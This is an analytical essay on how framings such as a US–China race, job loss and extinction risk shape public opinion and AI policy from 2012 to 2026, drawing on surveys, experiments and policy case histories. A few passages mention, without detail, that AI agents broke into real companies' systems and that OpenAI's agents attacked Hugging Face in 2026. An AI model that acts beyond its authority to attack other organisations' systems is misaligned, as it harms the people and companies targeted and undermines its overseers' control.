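No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested a message about the race with China, so the best evidence on the competition frame predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the American restrictions on chip exports. A new experiment would be more informative if its comparison group read nothing about a race.

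### Messages about jobs

Researchers have learned more about messages on AI's economic effects. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. They registered their plans in advance, which left them less room to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Most participants read a three-paragraph statement by one of three invented politicians. The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The third politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

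Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it. The table gives the effect of each statement in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
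| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement moved about seven people in 100 towards wanting intervention. But each politician offered both a forecast and a remedy, two of the elements in Entman's definition of a frame, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded people. The statements had little effect on which policies people wanted, though all three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution.

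People who wanted politicians to act weren't necessarily more willing to act themselves. No statement made people more willing to sign a petition, and only about 3% of the sample signed one on Change.org. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but the pessimistic statement, which most resembled a campaigner's warning, had no significant effect. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

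The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view. The optimistic politician's statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic politician's statement raised worries about jobs mainly among optimists. This suggests that many people don't yet hold firm political opinions about AI. Some groups became more polarised instead, including people over 65 and those whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

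About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy preferences. A frame that people hear repeatedly might have a more lasting effect, but this experiment couldn't test that because participants read the statements only once.

### Which warnings people find most compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) openly looked for messages that would lead the public to demand regulation. In October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them act, for instance by contacting their representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the risk of AI causing human extinction).

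Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw every message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

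This method prevents people from calling everything important, and it shows how far apart the messages are as well as their order. But it measures each message only against the others, so one would rank first and another last even if all 18, or none, would persuade someone to call a senator. Nobody in the test answered the same questions without reading any messages, so it doesn't show that even the top-ranked messages changed an opinion.

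The petition results give reason to doubt that talking about jobs would produce a movement. The pessimistic politician talked almost entirely about jobs, and made people want intervention without making them more willing to sign a petition. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe also suggest this, since people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

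Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that warnings of extinction did badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. If the last reason is important, the ranking may have changed since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of real companies.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, but the institute did not test this advice. Its three survey experiments, on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, compared people who read a message about AI and bias with people who read no message. One message described AI as amplifying the bias in society. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling people that AGI is unstoppable makes them give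 up on regulating it.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the AI industry think that warnings of extinction distract people from the problems AI is already causing. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that while people debate whether a future AI might kill everyone, they aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. He thinks this suits AI companies, because they can use the stewardship frame to present themselves as guardians against a catastrophe of their own making and avoid questions about workers, bias and democratic control.

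Much of O'Sullivan's evidence concerns governments and money. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but O'Sullivan says it placed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models. Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through rational calculation, paid for research on AI safety, and this funding drew young researchers to the field.

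An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, had already urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style uniform.

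Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed.

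| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six estimates go against the distraction claim. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the May 2024 experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests about three would look significant by chance even if all the true effects were zero. They therefore applied a stricter standard, under which only the rise of 0.18 was significant and the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed.

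The June experiment was larger and did not reproduce the drop in perceived impact. Its published figures imply that the true effect was probably between a drop of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.15 points. A large distraction effect on ordinary readers therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

A larger gap in the evidence is that separate ratings don't show which danger people would put first. A reader can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in their earlier experiments, but the published test relies on the separate ratings. The test also measures the effect of a few headlines read in one sitting, not years of coverage.

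Their participants came from an online panel, whereas O'Sullivan mostly complains about lawmakers, donors and researchers. Those groups could neglect present harms even if newspaper readers did not. Testing that part of his claim requires evidence of what legislatures debated and what donors funded.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This leaves open the possibility that it sometimes does.

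The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues is compatible with these results. Headlines about extinction can convince people that the danger is greater without giving them as compelling a reason to act as the prospect of losing their job.

### Whether Americans want to lead

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It found that 43% think it extremely or very important for their country to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% think it somewhat important, and 22% think it not too or not at all important. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

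Support seems much higher in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In a survey of 2,000 adults in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at six or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference between this figure and Pew Research Center's 43% a year later is not evidence that support fell, because RAND counted every answer above the midpoint, while Pew emphasised the strongest answers. Pew's total rises to 77% if it includes people who said leadership was "somewhat" important, and RAND's falls to 37% if it includes only those who answered ten, which the scale described as critical to the national interest.

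RAND interpreted the answers as strong agreement with the White House that AI is a contest America must win. But the survey asked about being the leader, which people can want for different reasons. Amodei wants a longer American lead so that companies have room to slow down, and he could give the same ten out of ten as someone who wants to abolish every rule. A high score therefore doesn't show support for racing, in the sense of avoiding rules that would slow one's own developers.

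Concern about China was about as strong, with 38% rating their concern at ten. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, the competition frame may work partly by linking AI to a rivalry people already care about.

Many Americans are also mistaken about who is ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Most measurements put the best American models four to nine months ahead. The mistake could matter because someone who thinks China already leads will hear a proposal to slow down as a proposal to fall further behind. In 2019 Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing the effect on opinion of accurate information about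 the two countries' abilities, which would still be a useful experiment.

### Whom people trust with advanced AI

The RAND survey also covered who should be in charge of AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% of the same 2,000 people rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable systems at six or more out of ten, and 48% rated it ten. The question described the overseer as "a responsible entity", which probably raised the ratings, since few people would object to one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, found support for regulating AI highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

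The Americans in RAND's survey were much less sure who should oversee AI. When asked which of several institutions they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, they most often chose "none of the above." Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. The US government and private firms each had moderate support.

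Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents had considered the list and trusted nobody on it, which would be a much bigger problem for anyone hoping to build a legitimate overseer. They also treat the answers as preferences about oversight, although the question was about who should run the systems. A person might want a company to operate an AI and a government to inspect it.

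People who were more worried about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. So the same person may lean towards national control after hearing about China and towards international control after hearing about safety, though the survey didn't test this by varying what people heard first.

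The stewardship frame requires more trust in developers than these surveys suggest people have. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. The question was about developers in general, so it doesn't show whether people would trust a company more if it had a reputation for care.

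### How majorities favour both leading and regulating

In early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little. The table compares these answers with Pew's.

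| | Leading in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 65% |
| Republicans | 54% | 53% |
| Democrats | 34% | 77% |

A small majority of Republicans takes each position. These results come from different samples, so they don't show how many people hold both views. In the RAND survey, however, the same people answered both questions, so if 72% rated American leadership six or higher and 78% rated oversight six or higher, at least 50% must have done both.

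Supporting both AI leadership and regulation isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a country might lead in AI and regulate it well. But the questions made it easy to support both, because none of them mentioned that leading might involve skipping safety tests or that regulation might shorten the lead. Politicians who want to win the race and politicians who want to restrain it can each cite a majority, and some voters will be in both majorities.

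Mentioning a policy's drawback may not be enough to find out how people weigh it. In the 2018 experiment, people tended to agree with both policies even though each was presented with a drawback, but the drawbacks were rather vague and participants never had to choose. A harder question would describe a company whose next model still needs three months of safety tests, explain that waiting would cut America's lead over China from eight months to six, and ask whether the government should make the company wait. Researchers could leave out the sentence about China for a random half of the sample. The difference between the two groups would measure how much support for testing drops when people think about the race.

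The answers might also depend on how much people care about AI. In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A voter can want more regulation and still choose a candidate for other reasons. The American polls were also taken before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and before the public argument about slowing down that followed in September. Both events may have made people's opinions about what they would give up firmer.

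## Text counts and case histories of frames in policy

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, and most also want AI regulated, so politicians can choose which majority to serve. Their choice depends partly on policy attention, which is the share of their limited time and effort they give to an issue, whatever they decide about it. A frame could change what lawmakers spend time on without changing any voter's opinion.

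### How a frame can direct attention

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the classic account of this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), and nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s most Americans associated civilian nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, handled nearly all the legislation, and its members mostly favoured the industry. When critics persuaded people to see reactors as a danger to health and the environment, other committees, state governments and courts claimed a role in nuclear policy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

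Different committees have also held hearings on AI. In July 2023 Amodei testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee at "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", and in May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at "Winning the AI Race". Judging by the titles, a witness would expect to discuss which rules he would accept at the first hearing and what is slowing him down at the second. But according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Amodei used his 2023 testimony to argue that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

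A frame can also keep a remedy from being proposed. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people exercise power by keeping an issue from coming to a decision, as well as by winning votes. A senator who believes the country is racing for its survival probably won't ask an aide to draft a bill to pause AI development, so no such bill comes to a vote. This kind of influence is hard to study because it leaves few records.

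More attention to the race need not mean less attention to safety. Suppose a committee spends ten hours a year on AI, four of them on safety. Warnings about China then persuade it to spend 20 hours on AI, five of them on safety. Safety's share has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the committee spends an hour more on it than before. To find out whether the competition frame crowds out other concerns, a researcher would have to count the time spent on those concerns as well as the mentions of China.

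### Newspaper articles from 2012 to 2020

In two studies, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted frames in the press. Both predate ChatGPT, so they show how the competition frame became established but not how common it is now.

For the earlier study, *Mainframes*, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters and two American outlets, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. An article counted if it described AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. The phrases "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all qualified. The researchers also recorded whether the writer used the frame to argue for a change, to explain the state of the world or to criticise the frame itself.

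Most writers used the frame to explain. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles that used the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

In the later study, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for four frames: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. The killer robots frame nearly matched it in 2015 but then fell to last place. Publications for foreign policy specialists came to discuss AI in more varied ways, while those for general readers converged on competition. CSET suggests that the specialists' language from 2012 to 2015 may have encouraged the wider public to see AI development as a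 contest.

But more than 95% of the articles, many of them ordinary financial reports, used none of the four frames. If that share also held in 2020, and about half of the remaining articles used the competition frame, at most about one article in 40 used it that year. CSET concluded that policymakers might still have room to shape how people talked about AI.

The figure of one in 40 could understate the frame's importance, since an official is more likely to base a policy on an essay in Foreign Affairs than on a report of a company's earnings. CSET also counted only articles, which is a larger problem. Baumgartner and Jones counted congressional hearings as well, so they could compare when coverage changed with when Congress took an interest.

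### What companies told the White House in 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Transformer reported that OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times, though that total means little without the length of the document or a count for other companies. Transformer's more revealing finding is that OpenAI invoked China in support of every policy it proposed, including looser copyright restrictions on the data it uses to train models.

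The table compares three of the submissions that Abiri quotes.

| Company | How it described the contest | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from a "patchwork" of rules |
| Google | A "global AI competition" that policy will decide | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models |
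| Anthropic | China is building powerful AI with military as well as civilian uses | Fewer barriers to rapid deployment, more energy, and federal agencies able to test powerful models quickly |

OpenAI and Google invoked the race between countries to ask for relief from US state laws, while Anthropic also used it to ask the government to examine models more closely. These documents are better evidence of what the companies thought would persuade the administration than of what they believed. Trump had already made American dominance the purpose of the plan, and applicants usually adopt the language of the person who decides. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

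### From Facebook's hearing to the chip controls

Mark Zuckerberg used the competition frame in April 2018, when senators questioned him about a scandal unrelated to China. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese ones. His prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

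Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, which is the outcome Zuckerberg would have wanted. But the two parties also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, and that dispute could have stopped a bill even without the argument about China. California did pass a privacy law within three months. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and sued in December 2020 to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but the commission lost that case in 2025.

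The frame fits the 2022 decision on chip controls more closely. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The next month the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

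Transformer, citing the magazine WIRED, traces the controls to several officials whose careers had overlapped at CSET and in the White House. So CSET, which warned that the competition frame could undermine cooperation on safety, had also employed people who helped turn that frame into policy.

Even this case doesn't prove that the frame caused the decision. Advanced chips help in designing weapons, so officials had a military reason to restrict exports and might have done so without any talk of a race. The competition frame probably did more to widen the purpose of the controls than to prompt them. According to Transformer, after ChatGPT appeared, leading members of the administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it lasting dominance. Denying China chips then became a way to win the race to AGI as well as to slow China's weapons programmes.

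### State laws and the attempt to block them

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

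The bill's opponents won, but Newsom's veto message gave a different reason from theirs. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. These may not have been his real reasons. But a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, even though the race with China had intensified because DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed Washington. If fear of losing to China had decided the veto, it should have weighed at least as heavily against SB 53, so the difference between the bills probably mattered more.

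Supporters of the competition frame suffered a clearer defeat in Washington. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Proponents warned that without the ban America would lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove it. The 99 included supporters of the ban, such as Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for it but voted to remove it once he had lost.

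The opponents raised other concerns and didn't need to deny that America was in a race with China. Republican governors objected to the federal government overriding their states, parents' groups worried about chatbots and children, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a law against imitating their voices. Defining the issue in new ways brought in new participants, as it had with nuclear power, and Cruz's committee could no longer settle it alone.

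### The Action Plan and the sale of chips

The AI Action Plan appeared three weeks after that vote. It began by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, and it proposed to remove regulatory barriers, build data centres faster, discourage state regulation and buy more AI for the government. The companies got much of what they had asked for, though not OpenAI's request on copyright. The plan also called for federal tests of frontier models for national security risks, and for research into how models work and how to control them. The administration was determined to win, but it still accepted some safety work when supporters of that work could present it as national security.

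The plan came out while Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for an AI conference. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests how a frame in one country could narrow the choices of officials in another.

The Trump administration changed what counted as winning. Biden's officials had seen beating China as keeping advanced chips away from it, while David Sacks saw it as having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, called the export controls "misguided". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem (2026)* notes that Nvidia had already taken a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold inventory because of a licensing requirement on one of its chips for the Chinese market. In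 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the change happened because American technology companies had made about as much money as they could under the controls and were looking for growth abroad. It also argues that the controls had stimulated Chinese innovation at least as much as they had contained it.

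The policy changed direction again on 16 November 2026, when, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the administration announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there, and it exempted companies headquartered in the United States.

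American officials restricted chip sales, allowed them, and then restricted them again, each time to beat China. The competition frame therefore can't explain which policy they chose, though it may explain what they argued about. Both sides claimed their policy would protect America's lead, and neither had much reason to ask whether racing for a lead was wise.

### Calls for restraint in 2026

In spring 2026, Senator Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that China was running a propaganda campaign and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

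At about the same time, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A proposal that looked disloyal when it came from Sanders was evidently acceptable from an administration that nobody suspected of wanting to lose the race. Richard Nixon's long record as an anti-communist gave him a similar advantage when he went to Beijing in 1972.

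The competition frame can even support arguments for talks with China. The former officials Chow interviewed said the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

In September, Trump answered Amodei's call for pacing by saying that a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI in check. Chinese state newspapers also attacked the proposal. Yet less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit still ended without a formal agreement on AI.

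The American and Chinese governments couldn't agree on what to call AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the new term. But the Chinese government's statement kept "AI" throughout, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by setting it beside the American one.

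The new name could matter in American politics. If people come to call every chatbot "superintelligence", campaigners who want to ban superintelligence will seem to want to ban all AI. Trump may not have intended this, but it would help him, since he can now say he is proud to lead the world in what they want to ban.

### What the talks with China covered

Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation at the first formal talks on AI between the US and China, held in Geneva in 2024. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, had also worked on the chip controls. In 2026 Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng took charge of the talks and held the first round alongside trade negotiations. According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, officials prepared the next round, set for 27 November, through the same trade channel.

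The advantage of this arrangement is that the trade negotiators meet often and report to the two leaders. The danger is that either side could treat safety as something to trade for tariff cuts or soybean purchases.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they would keep competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The new chip rule followed six days later. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

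Bessent later said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build, so someone who thinks America must win the race could accept all of them. This pattern would fit the idea that the competition frame had made a joint slowdown unthinkable, but cautious rivals also often begin with agreements like these. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their long-range missiles.

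Some influential people changed what they emphasised. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he warned in an essay against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though Wang had not asked for a ban.

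### Who promoted the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026) that technology companies and investors did much to promote the idea of a race with China. Lu's summary of their case for Transformer includes an example from 2017, when Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

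Military suppliers gained more directly. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America would own AI or its adversaries would, and Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that integrated AI into warfare fastest would win. Over the same period, Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. These examples show that the companies had a motive and repeated the message, but not that the message won the contracts, because armed forces buy software for many reasons. Lu accepts that some of the speakers believed what they said.

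He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, instead concluded from a review of the academic and policy literature that state actors and policy commentators largely drove the idea of an AI cold war, because they saw AI's military uses as vital to national security. CSET's earlier study fits both accounts, since it found that the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon all used the frame to argue for change.

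CSET found that the frame's share of AI articles in the three outlets it studied peaked in 2015, two years before China published the plan that alarmed Washington and three years before Zuckerberg's testimony. This timing makes it harder to blame one group for the frame. But CSET also counted articles about rivalry between companies, so the peak may have had little to do with China.

Technology companies also disagreed about chip controls. Anthropic asked for tighter ones, while Nvidia and an industry group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted them. Even if companies spread the idea of a race, doing so did not give them control over how governments used it.

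Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also financed CSET and RAND, two of the organisations she thinks shaped Biden's policy. This is an unusual strength of her account, because a writer who wanted to please that funder would probably have left both organisations out.

### Whether states sacrifice regulation

Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, thinks the frame has led many governments to accept what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's haste makes every country less safe.

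He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only on three assumptions: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation greatly slows innovation, and that winning adds more to security than careless development takes away. He rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and he thinks it foolish to give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. David Sacks would draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, that short leads make every month precious. Choosing between these views requires knowing whether a brief lead could ever be decisive.

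On the second assumption, Abiri replies that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. That may be true of rules about disclosure or testing, but it can't be true of every rule, since some are meant to slow developers down. For example, Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model in their own research, and the wait only serves its purpose if it delays them.

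His claim fits some government actions better than others. China's final rules for generative AI, published in July 2023, dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and relaxed its unrealistic demand for accuracy. But Abiri notes that many of the controls remained. Companies still had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values".

In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. This could be another example, though the Commission said it was doing so because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did not withdraw the AI Act.

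Trump's federal government comes closest to what Abiri describes, but California, New York and Illinois all passed binding AI laws while politicians were saying that regulation would help China. Defenders of Abiri can answer that these laws would have been stronger without the competition frame. California offers some support for this, because SB 1047 failed and the milder SB 53 became law. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that the frame stops states from regulating, but it is compatible with the claim that the frame weakens the laws they pass.

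### Party politics, money and incidents

It is easy to give the frame too much credit for a decision made for other reasons, as with Trump's first decision on AI. On 20 January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks cited the Chinese model as proof that Trump had been right. But the Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024, on the ground that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

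The effect of lobbying money is harder to separate from the effect of the frame, because donors often fund messages that use the frame. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. It opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority. If one of its candidates wins and votes against regulation, it is hard to tell whether the money or the message mattered more.

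The Biden administration imposed the chip controls in 2022 even though they cost Nvidia sales, so security officials' fears about China outweighed companies' financial interests. In 2025 much of the industry supported the proposed ban on state AI laws and used the race to argue for it, but the Senate removed it anyway. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that neither money nor the competition frame is enough by itself to decide policy.

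Incidents explain some of what happened in 2026. The two governments agreed in May to hold talks, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July can't have caused that decision. But the attack was still recent when they announced the channel for reporting incidents in September, and it may well have influenced them.

Before the November chip rule, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. The scandal made it harder to defend Nvidia's sales to China, but Bessent was already complaining that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict them. Trump delayed tougher limits because, as he told reporters, he didn't want to insult China just before his visit. He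 put a friendly summit ahead of the argument that every advantage over China was urgent.

Democrats won the midterm elections that month, so from January they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which hearings to hold and what to call them. They may keep the competition frame. At the 2025 hearing on winning the AI race, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that "we want to win against China."
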